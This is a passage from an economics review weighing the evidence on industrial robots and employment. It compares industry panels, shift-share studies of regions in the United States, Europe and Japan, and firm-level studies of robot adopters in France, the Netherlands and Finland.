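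Klenert and colleagues' study differs from Graetz and Michaels's in several ways. It covers only Europe, continues until 2015, and measures robots against the workforce of 1995, so the denominator does not change. The most important difference may be that it relies on fixed effects, like the country and industry effects above, instead of an instrument that separates factories from schools. Bekhtiar and colleagues found that industry effects alone moved their estimate for hours from clearly negative to about zero.

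However, fixed effects do not correct for growing industries buying more robots, and the size of the European estimate suggests that this happened. If one more robot per 1,000 workers raises employment by 1.3%, each robot creates 13 jobs. It is hard to see how one robot could cut costs enough to do that, so the estimate is better evidence that robots and jobs grew in the same places than that robots created the jobs.

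A panel that includes emerging economies gives the opposite result. Carbonero, Ernst and Weber (2018), in *Robots worldwide*, found that between 2005 and 2014 robots reduced employment slightly in developed countries and by 14% in emerging ones. Their instrument is an index of how many tasks robots could do. They also found that robots in developed countries reduce offshoring, which lowers employment in emerging economies. This could explain why including those economies makes the total effect more negative, since a panel of rich countries does not count jobs lost elsewhere.

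An estimate of 14% is still hard to believe as a measure of direct displacement. In a country with 100 million workers, it would mean 14 million jobs lost, nearly three times the number of industrial robots worldwide in 2025. The estimate may include the effects of some of the many other changes in emerging economies between 2005 and 2014.

Results also depend on the years studied, because the financial crisis hit industries unequally. For 2008 to 2015, Bekhtiar and colleagues found no significant effects of robots on productivity or prices. When they started in 2010 instead, the productivity estimates were about as large as those for 1993 to 2007, but too imprecise to be significant. Hours in manufacturing and mining rose significantly with robot use, although the replaceable hours instrument was weak in those years, with an F-statistic of about 7.

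Industry and regional studies also conflict within Europe. Chiacchio, Petropoulos and Pichler (2018) compared regions of six EU countries and found that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points. Both this result and that of the European industry panel can be right, because the two studies measure different things. A region with car plants may lose jobs relative to other regions because car making is declining everywhere, a trend that industry effects would remove. Its car plants may still have kept more workers than those in countries that bought fewer robots.

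### Using industry evidence to judge job losses

Bekhtiar and colleagues found no displacement in the industries with the most robots. They regard this as some evidence against a net loss of jobs, since direct losses should be largest there. This reasoning is sound enough for direct losses, but it leaves out business stealing between countries, such as German car makers winning sales from Italian ones. Bekhtiar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and draw no conclusion about economy-wide employment.

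Using German data, Benmelech and Zator found in *Robots and Firm Investment* that firms investing in robots increase employment, while industries and regions exposed to robots lose a modest number of jobs overall. Robots also account for less than 0.30% of total spending on equipment. The European Commission's *The impact of industrial robots on the EU economy* argues that robots are too concentrated to have played a large part in recent European employment trends, and that people often blame them for job losses that came with deindustrialisation.

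Industry panels are better suited to studying productivity than employment, because economists can measure an industry's productivity without knowing where its former workers went. Even for productivity, the evidence for a gain is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of its size. To study employment, Bekhtiar and colleagues recommend more detailed data on firms, individual workers or local labour markets.

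## Regional exposure: commuting zones and their equivalents

Industry panels do not track workers who leave an industry. Regional studies count everyone at work in an area, so they still include someone who moves from a car plant to a local hospital or restaurant. But the IFR counts robots by country and industry, not by town, so economists infer the number of robots in each area from the industries it had before the robots arrived.

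### Calculating a region's exposure

The usual method is a shift-share design, which gives each region a weighted average of national industry changes, with the region's initial industry shares as weights:

exposure(c) = Σ share(c,i) × robots(i)

Here share(c,i) is the share of region c's workers who were in industry i at the start, and robots(i) is the number of robots that industry i added nationwide per thousand workers. The symbol Σ means the sum over all industries. The table shows this calculation for two invented regions.

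| Industry | Robots added per 1,000 workers | Car region: share of jobs | Car region: share × robots | Food region: share of jobs | Food region: share × robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car making | 40 | 10% | 4.00 | 1% | 0.40 |
| Food | 5 | 5% | 0.25 | 15% | 0.75 |
| Everything else | 0 | 85% | 0 | 84% | 0 |
| **Exposure** | | | **4.25** | | **1.15** |

Each industry has the same robot figure in every region, so exposure differs only because regions began with different industries. Car making alone would put the car region 3.6 robots ahead, but food narrows the gap to 3.1. Economists can also replace the robot column with another measure of technology, such as a score based on patents.

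Acemoglu and Restrepo adjust each industry's increase in robots by subtracting the number it would have needed just to keep pace with its output. If an industry had 10 robots per thousand workers and its output grew by 20%, they subtract 2. Most industries had so few robots in 1993 that the adjustment hardly changes their figures.

### The American estimates

Acemoglu and Restrepo divide the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which approximate local labour markets, and use 19 industries, 13 of them in manufacturing. Between 1993 and 2007, exposure rose by less than 0.7 robots per thousand workers in many zones, but by 5 to 10 in parts of Texas and the old industrial belt around the Great Lakes. Their main outcomes are hourly wages and the share of the population in private-sector jobs.

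A simple comparison could mislead, because American car makers might have bought robots in response to unions pushing up wages, and a recession in Detroit would have affected both hiring and robot purchases there. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore use a second exposure measure as an instrument, based on the robots that the same industries added in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were all ahead of the United States in robotics. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that they thought it a poor guide to American adoption. The second measure uses each zone's industry shares in 1970, before robots could have altered them.

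An increase of one robot per thousand workers in the European measure was associated with declines of 0.45 percentage points in the employment rate and 0.88% in wages, and with an increase of 1.15 robots per thousand workers in the American measure. Dividing the two declines by 1.15 gives the local estimates. One more American robot per thousand workers lowers a zone's employment rate by 0.39 points (standard error 0.09) and its wages by 0.77% (standard error 0.15), relative to other zones. If the invented regions were American, the car region's employment rate would fall about 1.2 points more than the food region's.

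A 0.39-point fall in the share of people employed for each additional robot per thousand workers comes to about six jobs per robot. One robot per thousand workers is 0.6 robots per thousand people, and 0.39 points is 3.9 jobs per thousand people. The figure is high partly because it includes jobs lost in shops, construction and personal services as local incomes fell. Manufacturing accounts for only 0.16 points of the 0.45-point fall.

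About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs had left the labour force and were not counted as unemployed, so a study of unemployment alone would have missed most of the effect.

### From the local estimate to a national one

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the 120,000 robots added over the period eliminated about 400,000 jobs nationwide. The loss would have been about 756,000 if each robot had eliminated about six jobs across the country as a whole. Their estimate comes from a model in which each zone sells goods nationwide and services only locally. Robots in one zone make goods cheaper everywhere, and households in every zone share the extra capital income. These gains are part of the missing intercept, which comparisons between zones can't measure, so they have to be calculated from the model.

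The calculation has three steps:

1. Set eight quantities from outside evidence. For example, using a robot for a task cuts its cost by 30%, a robot does the work of three people, and traded goods make up a quarter of spending.
2. Solve for the two quantities still unknown, which are how strongly the supply of labour responds to wages and how fast the cost of robot services rises with local demand. The solution is the pair of values at which the model reproduces the two local estimates, 0.39 and 0.77.
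3. Let robots spread nationwide in the model and add up the effects, including the gains that cross from one zone to another.

One more robot per thousand workers is estimated to lower the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42%.

The model has two unknowns and is fitted to two local estimates, so it matches those estimates by construction, and the match is no evidence that the model is right. Its prediction for the number of robots is a more useful check: it predicts a 136% increase, and the actual increase was 139%. Acemoglu and Restrepo also report that reasonable changes to the main values taken from outside the model make little difference.

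Changing the model itself makes much more difference. In their 2017 working paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo had a local estimate of 0.37 points, almost the same as in the version published three years later. Their preferred national estimate was 0.34, or 0.18 if they counted only the losses in the industries most exposed to robots. The preferred national estimate fell by about 40% between the working paper and the published version.

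### Two ways to justify the comparison

Econometricians have given two accounts of what makes a shift-share design valid. *Bartik Instruments* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift, 2020), whose title is another name for shift-share instruments, bases validity on the industry shares. On this account, the design resembles a difference-in-differences comparison of regions with different industries, and it is valid if, without automation, places with many car workers would have developed like places with few.

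Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2018), in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs*, start from the industry changes instead. They show that the regional estimate is identical to one from a regression with one observation per industry. The reason is that the order of addition does not matter:

Σ exposure(c) × y(c) = Σ robots(i) × Y(i), where Y(i) = Σ share(c,i) × y(c)

On the left, y(c) is the change in employment in region c after removing the effect of the controls, and the sum runs over regions. On the right, the sum runs over industries, and Y(i) adds up the same changes, with the most weight on regions that specialise in industry i. The design can therefore work even if car towns differ from other towns in many ways, provided that which industries got robots was as good as random and that there are many such industries, none of them too large.

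Measuring the industry changes abroad fits this second account better. *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026) makes this argument for research on Chinese imports, the model for the robot instrument, noting that using China's exports to comparable economies isolates causes that lie in China. Borusyak and colleagues add that relying on the shares generally fails if some unobserved industry change also reaches regions through those shares. They give automation as an example for the import studies, and imports could pose the same problem for the robot studies.

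The American robot study does not fit either account well. It covers only 19 industries, and the car industry had 38% of the robots, so the variation is far from a set of many small, independent changes. In practice, the results depend a good deal on the assumption that car regions had no other troubles of their own.

### Whether European adoption reflects technology

The instrument is valid only if European factories bought robots because robots improved, and not because of something that also eliminated American jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo name two ways this condition could fail. Import competition or rising wages may have hit the same industries in Europe and the United States, and the decline of an American industry may have encouraged its foreign competitors to automate.

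Acemoglu and Restrepo's industry data resolve part of this. The industries that adopted the most robots were not the ones most exposed to Chinese imports. Between 1992 and 2007, output grew by 2% to 4% a year in car making, plastics and chemicals, and metal products, which used many robots, while it shrank in textiles and paper, which used few. Falling demand is therefore unlikely to explain the job losses in robot-using industries. Controlling for exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea leaves the estimates much the same. They attribute Europe's lead in adopting robots largely to ageing, which left factories short of middle-aged production workers.

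Other labour-saving technology is harder to rule out. A factory that installs robots may also install conveyors, sensors and software that the IFR doesn't count. Controls for computers and total capital barely change the estimate, but Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that it may include the effects of other technology installed alongside robots. This matters little for measuring automation's overall effect on these areas, but a good deal for the claim that one robot eliminates six jobs.

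### Car making and other local shocks

The share of a region's jobs that are in car making explains 67% of the variation in exposure across commuting zones. In a 2018 draft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show how to measure an industry's influence on a shift-share estimate. The estimate is a weighted sum of separate estimates, each using one industry's share as the instrument, and the weights add up to one. In the American study, car making has a weight of 50% to 90%, depending on the controls. Anything else that hurt car-making regions after 1990 could therefore distort the result.

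Acemoglu and Restrepo split exposure into robots in car making and robots in all other industries. With the full controls, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment rate by 0.46 percentage points if the robot is in car making and by 0.37 if it is in another industry. The second estimate is statistically significant on its own (standard error 0.12), and it is the best reply to the objection because a crisis confined to car making could not produce it. When they removed the 1% of zones with the highest exposure, seven of which are in Michigan, the estimated effect grew from 0.45 to 0.57.

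Chinese imports do not seem to explain the result either. They reduced the employment rate in exposed areas by about 1 percentage point, more than robots did, but controlling for them leaves the robot estimate unchanged. The control for textiles, paper and printing matters more, since the employment estimates are about 30% smaller without it. The control is sensible because towns that specialised in these industries had few robots but lost many jobs for other reasons. Leaving it out makes the less exposed zones look worse and so understates the job losses from robots in the more exposed ones.

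The main test shows little sign of pre-trends. Between 1970 and 1990, the employment rate in zones that would later be exposed changed by 0.006 points per robot relative to others, with a standard error of 0.07. When all zones are weighted equally, regardless of population, the figure is −0.22 with a standard error of 0.15. That is not statistically significant, but it is consistent with an earlier decline as large as the later effect. Controlling for each zone's earlier change in employment does not alter the main estimate, which makes an earlier decline a less likely explanation for it.

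In *Robots are not always bad for employment and wages*, Sequeira, Garrido and Santos (2020) reanalysed American commuting zones over the same years and reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that the effect on employment turns positive once robot use passes a certain level. The estimate grows when the most exposed zones are removed, which is at least compatible with an effect that levels off at high exposure. But if the turning point is high, very few zones lie beyond it, and most of those are in one state with one dominant industry.

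### Where the robots went within an industry

The exposure formula assigns a car plant in Kentucky as many robots per worker as one in Michigan. In practice, robots are spread much less evenly, because most plants may have none even in industries that use them heavily.

If car towns randomly got more or fewer robots than the formula predicts, the errors would roughly cancel out, though the estimate would be less precise. A systematic difference would bias the estimate. If the most exposed zones added 50% more robots than predicted, perhaps because their plants were larger, the same fall in employment would be spread over more robots, and the effect of each would be a third smaller than estimated.

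Acemoglu and Restrepo had no count of robots by commuting zone, but they had the locations of integrators, the companies that install and program robots. They found more integrators in more exposed zones. This supports the assumption that robots went roughly where the formula places them, but it cannot show whether the formula's number of robots per worker is right.

### Standard errors when regions share industries

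If a rise in fuel prices hurts car makers everywhere, employment falls in Detroit, Lansing and car towns in other states for the same reason. Conventional standard errors are calculated as if these falls were largely separate pieces of evidence, so they understate how far chance could have moved the estimate. Grouping zones by state accounts only for the link between zones in the same state, such as Detroit and Lansing.

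Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018), in *Shift-Share Designs*, measured how often regressions of this kind find effects that don't exist. They kept the real employment changes in the 722 commuting zones from 2000 to 2007 and the real industry shares, but replaced the industry changes with random numbers, 30,000 times. The random numbers had no effect on employment, so a sound test should have found a significant effect in about 5% of the samples. With standard errors grouped by state, the test found a significant effect on the employment rate in 38% of them, and without grouping in 48%. The typical grouped standard error was less than half what it should have been.

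The correction in effect groups the evidence by industry instead of by place. In the same exercise, it reduced the rate of false findings to between 4% and 9%. When applied to research on Chinese imports, it widened the confidence intervals by 23% to 66%, but the effects remained significant.

If the standard error in the American robot study were too small by the same factor as in the random samples, the correct value would be about 0.2 instead of 0.09, and the local estimate of −0.39 would be right at the threshold of significance. The understatement is probably smaller than that, because the random samples had no controls, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo control for several of the largest industry shocks. They also recalculated their standard errors using the method of Borusyak and colleagues and found no systematic difference.

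That reply is weaker than it looks, because Adão and colleagues found that even their corrected test gives too many false positives when there are few industries or when one is much larger than the rest, and the robot data have both problems. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026), which uses the same instrument, also warns about concentrated exposure and adds a second measure of automation based on routine jobs. The American losses are probably real, since many versions of the regression show them, but the true margin of error is likely wider than the published one.

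### Germany, Italy and Japan

Dauth and colleagues found that new service jobs made up for the manufacturing jobs lost in exposed German areas, though Benmelech and Zator found a modest overall loss. The German and American results agree on manufacturing but conflict on services, where exposed American zones lost jobs. There is less regional evidence for Italy. Chiacchio and colleagues found losses across six EU countries, including Italy, but their pooled estimate cannot isolate the Italian effect.

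Evidence from Japan appears to directly contradict evidence from the United States. Adachi and colleagues compared Japanese commuting zones over 15-year periods between 1978 and 2017, using falling robot prices as the instrument. In their main table, one more robot per thousand workers raises employment by 1.9%, slightly less than the 2.2% given in the paper's introduction. The next table compares their results with those of Acemoglu and Restrepo.

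| Effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people employed | −1.7% | +1.9% |
| Population | No consistent effect | +1.8% |
| Share of the population in work | −0.39 points | +0.12 points (not significant) |
| Hourly wages | −0.8% | +4.0% |

The number of jobs rose in exposed Japanese areas, but the population rose almost as much, so the share of people in work hardly changed. Some of the gain may therefore have come at the expense of other parts of Japan. Average hours per worker also fell by 1.9%, so total hours worked were about the same.

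The Japanese study found no clear effect on the share of people in work, and the contrast with the United States is smaller on this measure than in the figures for jobs. The two estimates still differ by about 0.5 points, slightly more than twice the standard error of the difference, and wages moved in opposite directions in the two countries.

The Japanese job gain is also fragile. The estimate of 1.9% has a standard error of 0.95, so it is only just significant. The instrument is also a shift-share measure, built from 13 industries and the prices of six categories of robot. If the problem that Adão and colleagues describe affects it even slightly, chance could explain the gain in jobs, though it is unlikely to explain the gain in wages, which is estimated much more precisely.

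### What could explain the contrast

Adachi and colleagues suggest that Japan adopted robots early partly because long-term contracts, seniority-based pay and company-level unions made workers less opposed to them. These institutions could also influence how robots affect jobs. In Germany, exposed factory workers tended to stay at their plants and could keep spending their wages locally, which might be why German services did not shrink as American ones did. The institutional explanation is plausible, but the three countries differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to test it.

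When robot prices fell by 1%, a Japanese industry's domestic sales rose by about 0.8%, while its exports showed no significant change. The data therefore do not support the explanation that robots raised employment in Japan by taking sales from foreign competitors, although the export estimate is imprecise and does not exclude a rise of 0.5%.

**The period.** The number of robots per worker in Japan rose rapidly in the 1980s, before the American study begins, and cheaper goods may have found more new buyers then. Adachi and colleagues found tentative signs of the opposite, with the job gains coming late in their period. In the United States the choice of years changes the size of the effect but not its direction, as these estimates by Acemoglu and Restrepo show:

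| Years | Employment rate | Hourly wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2007 | −0.39 points | −0.8% |
| 1990–2014 | −0.25 points | −1.1% |
| 2000–2007 | −0.59 points | −1.2% |
| 2000–2014 | −0.34 points | −1.6% |

The employment losses are smaller and the wage losses larger when the period runs to 2014. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that wages kept falling in exposed zones and that this brought back some of the jobs.

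The two studies may have measured the effects of different kinds of automation because their instruments differ. In the task framework, a fall in the price of robots makes the tasks they already do cheaper. Firms save money and no worker loses a task, so there is a productivity effect without displacement. When robots become able to do new tasks, both effects occur. The Japanese instrument is based on robot prices. The American one is based on how many robots European industries added, which should reflect more of the expansion into new tasks. Adachi and colleagues assume that lower prices and new capabilities usually go together, so their estimate includes some displacement, but probably less than the American one.

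Of the four explanations, the choice of instrument has the most theory behind it and is the easiest to test. Japan exports robots worldwide, and Adachi and colleagues propose using its robot prices to study other countries. If American commuting zones still lost jobs when cheaper Japanese robots drove adoption, the instrument would not explain the contrast.

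## Robot adoption in firms

Regional studies estimate robot adoption from each area's mix of industries. Firm-level studies use records of which firms bought robots, and can track employment at each firm before and after the purchase. Most firm-level studies find that adopters end up employing more people than similar firms without robots. Economists disagree about whether robots cause this growth or whether growing firms are more likely to buy robots.

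### How economists identify adopters

Many studies use customs records to identify firms that adopt robots. Industrial robots have their own product code, and because Japan and Germany account for half of world robot exports, other countries import many of theirs. Humlum used import records for Denmark, and Dixon, Hong and Wu used them for Canada. In the Netherlands, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen count a firm as an adopter once its robot imports since 2009 exceed about €2,500. Only 218 of the 46,914 firms in their data ever met this definition.

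Import records leave out robots bought from domestic suppliers and include robots that a dealer will resell. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) therefore adds a government survey, suppliers' client lists and tax files to the French customs data. It identifies 598 adopters among 55,390 manufacturing firms between 2010 and 2015. Only 275 of these appear as adopters in the customs data, according to the online appendix, so a French study that relied on imports alone would miss more than half of them.

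Koch and colleagues used survey answers from Spanish firms. A survey should capture robots from domestic suppliers, but respondents can misremember, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a firm with one robot from a firm with a hundred.

Other researchers measure spending. In a Dutch study, Bessen and colleagues look for years in which a firm spent unusually large amounts on outside automation services. *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2022) mainly uses the value of all industrial equipment on French firms' balance sheets. It also uses narrower measures, including imports of automated machinery and of robots alone. Since robots make up a tiny fraction of equipment spending, a result for all equipment may not hold for robots.

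### How an event study works

An event study is a difference-in-differences comparison that lines firms up by the number of years before or after an event, here the purchase of a first robot. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, estimate an equation like this for French manufacturers:

y(i,t) = firm(i) + industry(i,t) + Σ β(k) × D(i,t,k) + u(i,t)

Here y is the logarithm of firm i's employment in year t. The firm term controls for permanent differences in size, and the industry term controls for changes common to all firms in that industry and year. D equals 1 if year t is k years after the firm's first robot, with negative values of k for the years before. Each β(k) shows how far adopters were ahead of or behind other firms in year k, relative to a base year. The values before adoption show any pre-trend.

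Even a clear picture of what happened can leave the effect of the robot open. Suppose an adopter's employment, relative to similar firms, develops like this:

| Years since adoption | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative employment | 91 | 94 | 97 | 100 | 102 | 103 | 103 |

The firm's average employment is 9% higher in the three years after adoption than in the three years before, but employment was already growing by 3 points a year. If employment at adoption is set to 100, it reached 103 by the third year. If the earlier growth would have continued without the robot, employment would have reached 109, so the robot reduced it by about 5.5%. If growth would have stopped anyway, employment would have stayed at 100, and the robot raised it by 3%.

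### Adopters employ more people

Koch and colleagues (Spain), Dixon, Hong and Wu (Canada) and Humlum (Denmark) all found that firms that adopted robots increased employment relative to other firms. In the Netherlands, output at adopters rose by about 15%, and Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen describe their firm-level estimates as very similar in size to those for Spain.

In France, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo compared adopters with other firms in the same industry and commuting zone, controlling for size and productivity in 2010. Over the next five years, hours worked grew by 10.9% more at the adopters (standard error 2.0) and value added by about 20% more. Labour's share of value added fell by 4.3 percentage points, and production workers' share of employment by 1.6 points. Adopters used less labour per euro of output even as they hired, which fits a displacement effect alongside a larger expansion.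 The gain in hours falls to 5.4% when the researchers give larger firms more weight.

### Growing firms buy robots

Bonfiglioli and colleagues object that none of these studies uses variation in automation that is independent of a firm's own prospects. In their model, automation has a fixed cost, such as the time of engineers and managers. A firm with more orders can spread that cost over more output, so rising demand leads it to hire and automate at the same time.

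In the same model, automating slightly more tasks changes the logarithm of employment at this rate:

(ε − 1) × ln(w/r) − 1/(1 − κ)

Here ε is the elasticity of demand for the firm's product, w/r is the wage relative to the cost of a machine, and κ is the share of tasks already automated. The first term is the productivity effect and the second is the displacement effect. If ε is 4 and labour costs twice as much as a machine, the productivity effect is about 2.1. With 20% of its tasks automated, a firm has a displacement effect of 1.25, so it would hire as it automates further. At 60% the displacement effect is 2.5, so the firm would shed workers. Automation can therefore raise employment at adopting firms in theory, but the fact that adopters grow doesn't show that automation caused the growth.

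The French import data give good reason to suspect that demand rises before firms adopt robots. Adopters' sales and employment grew faster than other firms' for five years before they imported their first robot, and their lead in employment growth gradually disappeared afterwards, much as in the invented example. A simple before-and-after comparison still shows an employment gain of about 11%, almost exactly what Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found. The two teams therefore found similar growth among adopters but explain it differently.

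Aghion and colleagues, however, find no pre-trend. They mainly study what happens when a firm makes an unusually large addition to its equipment. Employment is about 22% higher (0.2 in logarithms) in the year of the investment and about 49% higher (0.4) after ten years. Their results for robot imports alone are similar.

Part of the difference may come from how the two studies model employment. Aghion and colleagues model employment growth and allow each firm its own average growth rate, so a firm that had always grown faster than its industry would show no pre-trend. The same firm would show a pre-trend in the model used by Bonfiglioli and colleagues, which explains the level of employment. Neither test would detect a boom that starts in the year a firm invests.

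The event studies cannot settle the matter, so the three French teams' other comparisons carry most of the weight.

### Losses at competitors

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo contribute a measure of how much each firm competes with robot adopters, but they do not use an instrumental variable. If a firm makes 60% of its sales in an industry where adopters have half the market, and the rest in an industry with no adopters, its competitors' adoption is 30%. Firms with the same main industry differ on this measure because they sell different mixes of other products.

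"Competing with Robots," a study of French manufacturing firms, estimates that when firms are weighted by size, a firm's employment is 2.5% lower for every 10 percentage points of adoption by its competitors. At the average adoption rate in the data, about 20%, adopters' own gains raise industry employment by 0.7% and losses at competitors lower it by 3.9%, for a net fall of 3.2%.

That total is less certain than the separate findings. The estimate of 2.5 for competitors has a standard error of 1.1 points. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from a loss of about 6.5% to roughly zero. The unweighted estimates would imply a gain of about 0.5%. The weighted estimates are better for an industry total because large firms employ most of the people, but they make the result depend on a few big companies.

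Selection could bias the total in either direction. If adopters were well-run firms that would have grown anyway, the 0.7% overstates what robots contributed, which on its own would make the true loss larger. But those firms would also have taken customers from competitors without robots, so robots did not cause all of the 3.9% either. The total measures the effect of robots only if firms that compete with many adopters had no other reason to fall behind. In the published version, the three economists describe the result as a negative association.

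### Cheaper machines from foreign suppliers

Aghion and colleagues look for cases in which a firm's machines became cheaper or better for reasons unrelated to the firm. French manufacturers tend to stay with their suppliers. Those that imported machines for 15 years bought from the same main supplier for an average of 13 of those years. So when Dutch makers of food machinery improve their products, French firms that already buy from them benefit more than firms that buy elsewhere.

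The instrument is a shift-share measure:

Z(i) = Σ s(i,n) × g(n)

Each n is a type of machine from a particular country, such as packing machines from the Netherlands. The term s(i,n) is n's share of firm i's machine imports between 1996 and 2000. The term g(n) is the later growth in imports of n into Switzerland and EU countries other than France, calculated as the change in imports between two five-year periods divided by the total for both periods. If those imports rise from 100 to 150, g is 50/250, or 0.2. If n made up 60% of a French firm's machine imports, and the rest were of a type with no growth, the firm's Z would be 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12.

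A 10% rise in the value of equipment, as predicted by this instrument, raises a firm's employment by about 3.7% (standard error 1.3). The instrument does not predict employment growth in earlier years, which supports the design. The same method gives an employment gain of 9.3% for whole industries (standard error 1.7).

The industry estimate is surprisingly large, since business stealing within France should make it smaller than the firm estimate. New firms explain part of the difference, because the industry estimate falls to about 6% when Aghion and colleagues leave out entry and exit. They attribute the rest to trade, arguing that French industries expand at the expense of foreign ones. Without the instrument, 10% more equipment goes with 4.0% more employment in industries facing strong import competition and 1.7% more in the others. Only the first estimate is statistically significant,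 but the difference between the two is 1.6 times its standard error, so the evidence that the gains depend on trade is weak.

The design works only if a supplier's sales elsewhere in Europe grow because its machines have become better or cheaper. It fails if, for example, demand for packaged food rises across Europe, because food companies everywhere would then buy packing machines and hire workers. Aghion and colleagues guard against this in their comparison of firms by removing changes common to each broad industry. They can't do so to the same extent in their comparison of industries, so a demand boom could inflate that estimate.

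Even if the instrument is valid, it may identify the effects of only one kind of automation. It covers firms that already import machines, and cheaper machines could make these firms more productive at tasks they had already automated while displacing few workers. Aghion and colleagues reply that first-time buyers show similar gains in their event studies. They also find that labour's share of value added falls, which in the task framework indicates that machines took over new tasks, but this fall is only marginally significant when they use the instrument.

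### Firms with many replaceable workers

Bonfiglioli and colleagues use firm and industry characteristics from before most robots arrived. One is the share of a firm's 1994 workforce in occupations that robots can replace, such as welding. The other is how many robots other firms in its industry already had, relative to their capital. They multiply the two because a firm has little reason to adopt robots unless it has both replaceable workers and a production process suited to robots.

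Suppose that one maker of car parts has many replaceable workers and another has few, and that two wine makers differ in the same way. Robots are much better suited to making car parts than to making wine. If the firm with more replaceable workers falls further behind the other in car parts than in wine, researchers using this design attribute the extra gap to robots.

They find such a gap. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile on both characteristics is associated with employment falling by an additional 0.36 percentage points a year, which would come to roughly 3.6% over a decade. Value added per worker rises. The result holds when they control for each firm's initial skills and capital, its main export product, and the possibility that routine jobs fared differently in industries suited to robots.

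In one check, Bonfiglioli and colleagues find that the estimated job loss is just as large among firms that never imported a robot. They present this as evidence that the result does not depend on incomplete import records, since these firms may have bought robots in France. But the same increase in exposure raises the share of firms that start importing robots by only about 0.7 percentage points. If those firms accounted for the whole loss, each would have to cut roughly half of its workforce every year. Bonfiglioli and colleagues warn against this reading of the adoption result because it captures only whether a firm starts importing and depends on few firms. In a separate calculation, they attribute to robots a 2.8% annual fall in employment at adopters relative to other firms.

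Robots missing from the import records can probably explain only a little of the discrepancy, because adopters make up about 1% of French manufacturing firms even on the fuller list. Competition from adopters may explain more. Other machines or moving production abroad may also have eliminated the same jobs in the same industries. The estimate measures how robots affect the firms that buy them only if none of these factors mattered much.

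The finding also depends on how the researchers measure an industry's suitability for robots. When they include other machines for lifting, loading and welding, the estimated job loss halves and is no longer statistically significant. When they use American robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics, which are divided into only 13 manufacturing sectors, the estimated effect on jobs becomes positive but is also insignificant. The researchers consider those sectors too broad to separate automation from other changes.

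### Workers at adopting firms

Bessen and colleagues found that more workers leave a Dutch firm after its spending on outside automation services rises sharply.

Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen found that total hours rose at firms in the Netherlands that adopted robots, but the hours of individual workers fell by about 2%. Both findings can be correct because the firm total includes new recruits, while the worker data cover only current and former employees.

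The evidence that workers in blue-collar routine jobs do worse than their colleagues is stronger than the evidence that their pay falls. When the researchers follow the same individuals, a wage loss of about 1% remains, but its standard error is just as large. Relative to colleagues at the same firm in the same year, these workers' wages fell by 2.3% (standard error 0.8), and their chance of still being employed fell by about 1.2 percentage points. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen think strict Dutch dismissal rules kept the effect on employment small, so job losses could be larger where firms can lay people off more easily.

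When competitors adopt robots, pay changes in a similar way. Wages fall for workers whose tasks robots can do and rise for other workers, perhaps because demand for the other workers' skills grows across the industry.

### Technology grants in Finland

An ideal experiment would give machines to some firms at random. *Winners and Losers of Technology Grants* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2025) comes closer to this than the robot studies do. It covers EU-funded grants that helped small and medium-sized Finnish manufacturers buy new machinery between 1994 and 2018, and compares firms that won a grant with applicants that did not. Every applicant wanted to invest, so this comparison removes much of the difference between growing firms and the rest.

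Officials still chose which firms received grants. *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* (2022), an earlier version of the study, reports that they rejected about 15% of applications. Some of the reasons had little to do with a firm's prospects, such as a missed deadline, a plan to buy used machinery or a regional budget that had run out. Others could bias the comparison between winners and losers, because officials also turned down firms with financial problems and projects on which they expected a grant to have no effect. The researchers used machine learning on the officials' written evaluations to match winners with losers that had received similar assessments. Investment, employment and skills had followed similar paths in the two groups before they applied.

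Winning a grant raised employment by 23%, with no detectable change in the mix of skills. Small firms received priority, and a separate comparison based on changes in the size limit for these firms supports this result.

The Finnish study is good evidence that subsidised machinery can create jobs at the firms that buy it, but much weaker evidence about automation, because the grants seem to have paid for little automation. Revenue rose, but Hirvonen and colleagues detected no change in productivity or in labour's share of income. In their grant applications, 74% of firms mentioned expansion and only 14% gave reasons related to their workforce. One manufacturer bought a robot and a computer-controlled cutting machine to make better pistons than its old equipment could produce.

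The average grant was also only about €80,000, and the estimate applies to firms whose decision to invest depended on the grant. The effect may be very different at a large factory that installs a line of welding robots with its own money.

### Disagreements that remain

Growth at firms that adopt robots is compatible with losses at their competitors and among their own production workers. Two disagreements among French studies are harder to reconcile.

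Bonfiglioli and colleagues conclude that robots reduce employment at the firms that use them, while Aghion and colleagues conclude that automation increases it. They disagree partly because they study different machines, since the losses shrink when Bonfiglioli and colleagues include other equipment. But Aghion and colleagues also report gains after robot imports, so the two studies still conflict over robots. Those gains come from event studies, which can't rule out a simultaneous boom, and the instrument applies to a much wider range of machinery. The evidence that cheaper machinery raises a firm's employment is fairly strong, especially with the Finnish results, but neither a gain nor a loss is well established for robots alone.

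The second disagreement is about employment in whole industries. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo estimate a loss, while Aghion and colleagues estimate a gain. Both teams count French jobs, including any that French firms win from foreign competitors, so trade alone cannot explain the difference. Aghion and colleagues' estimate includes effects common to all firms in an industry, such as extra demand when its products become cheaper, which the other estimate omits. The studies also differ in the machines and years they cover.

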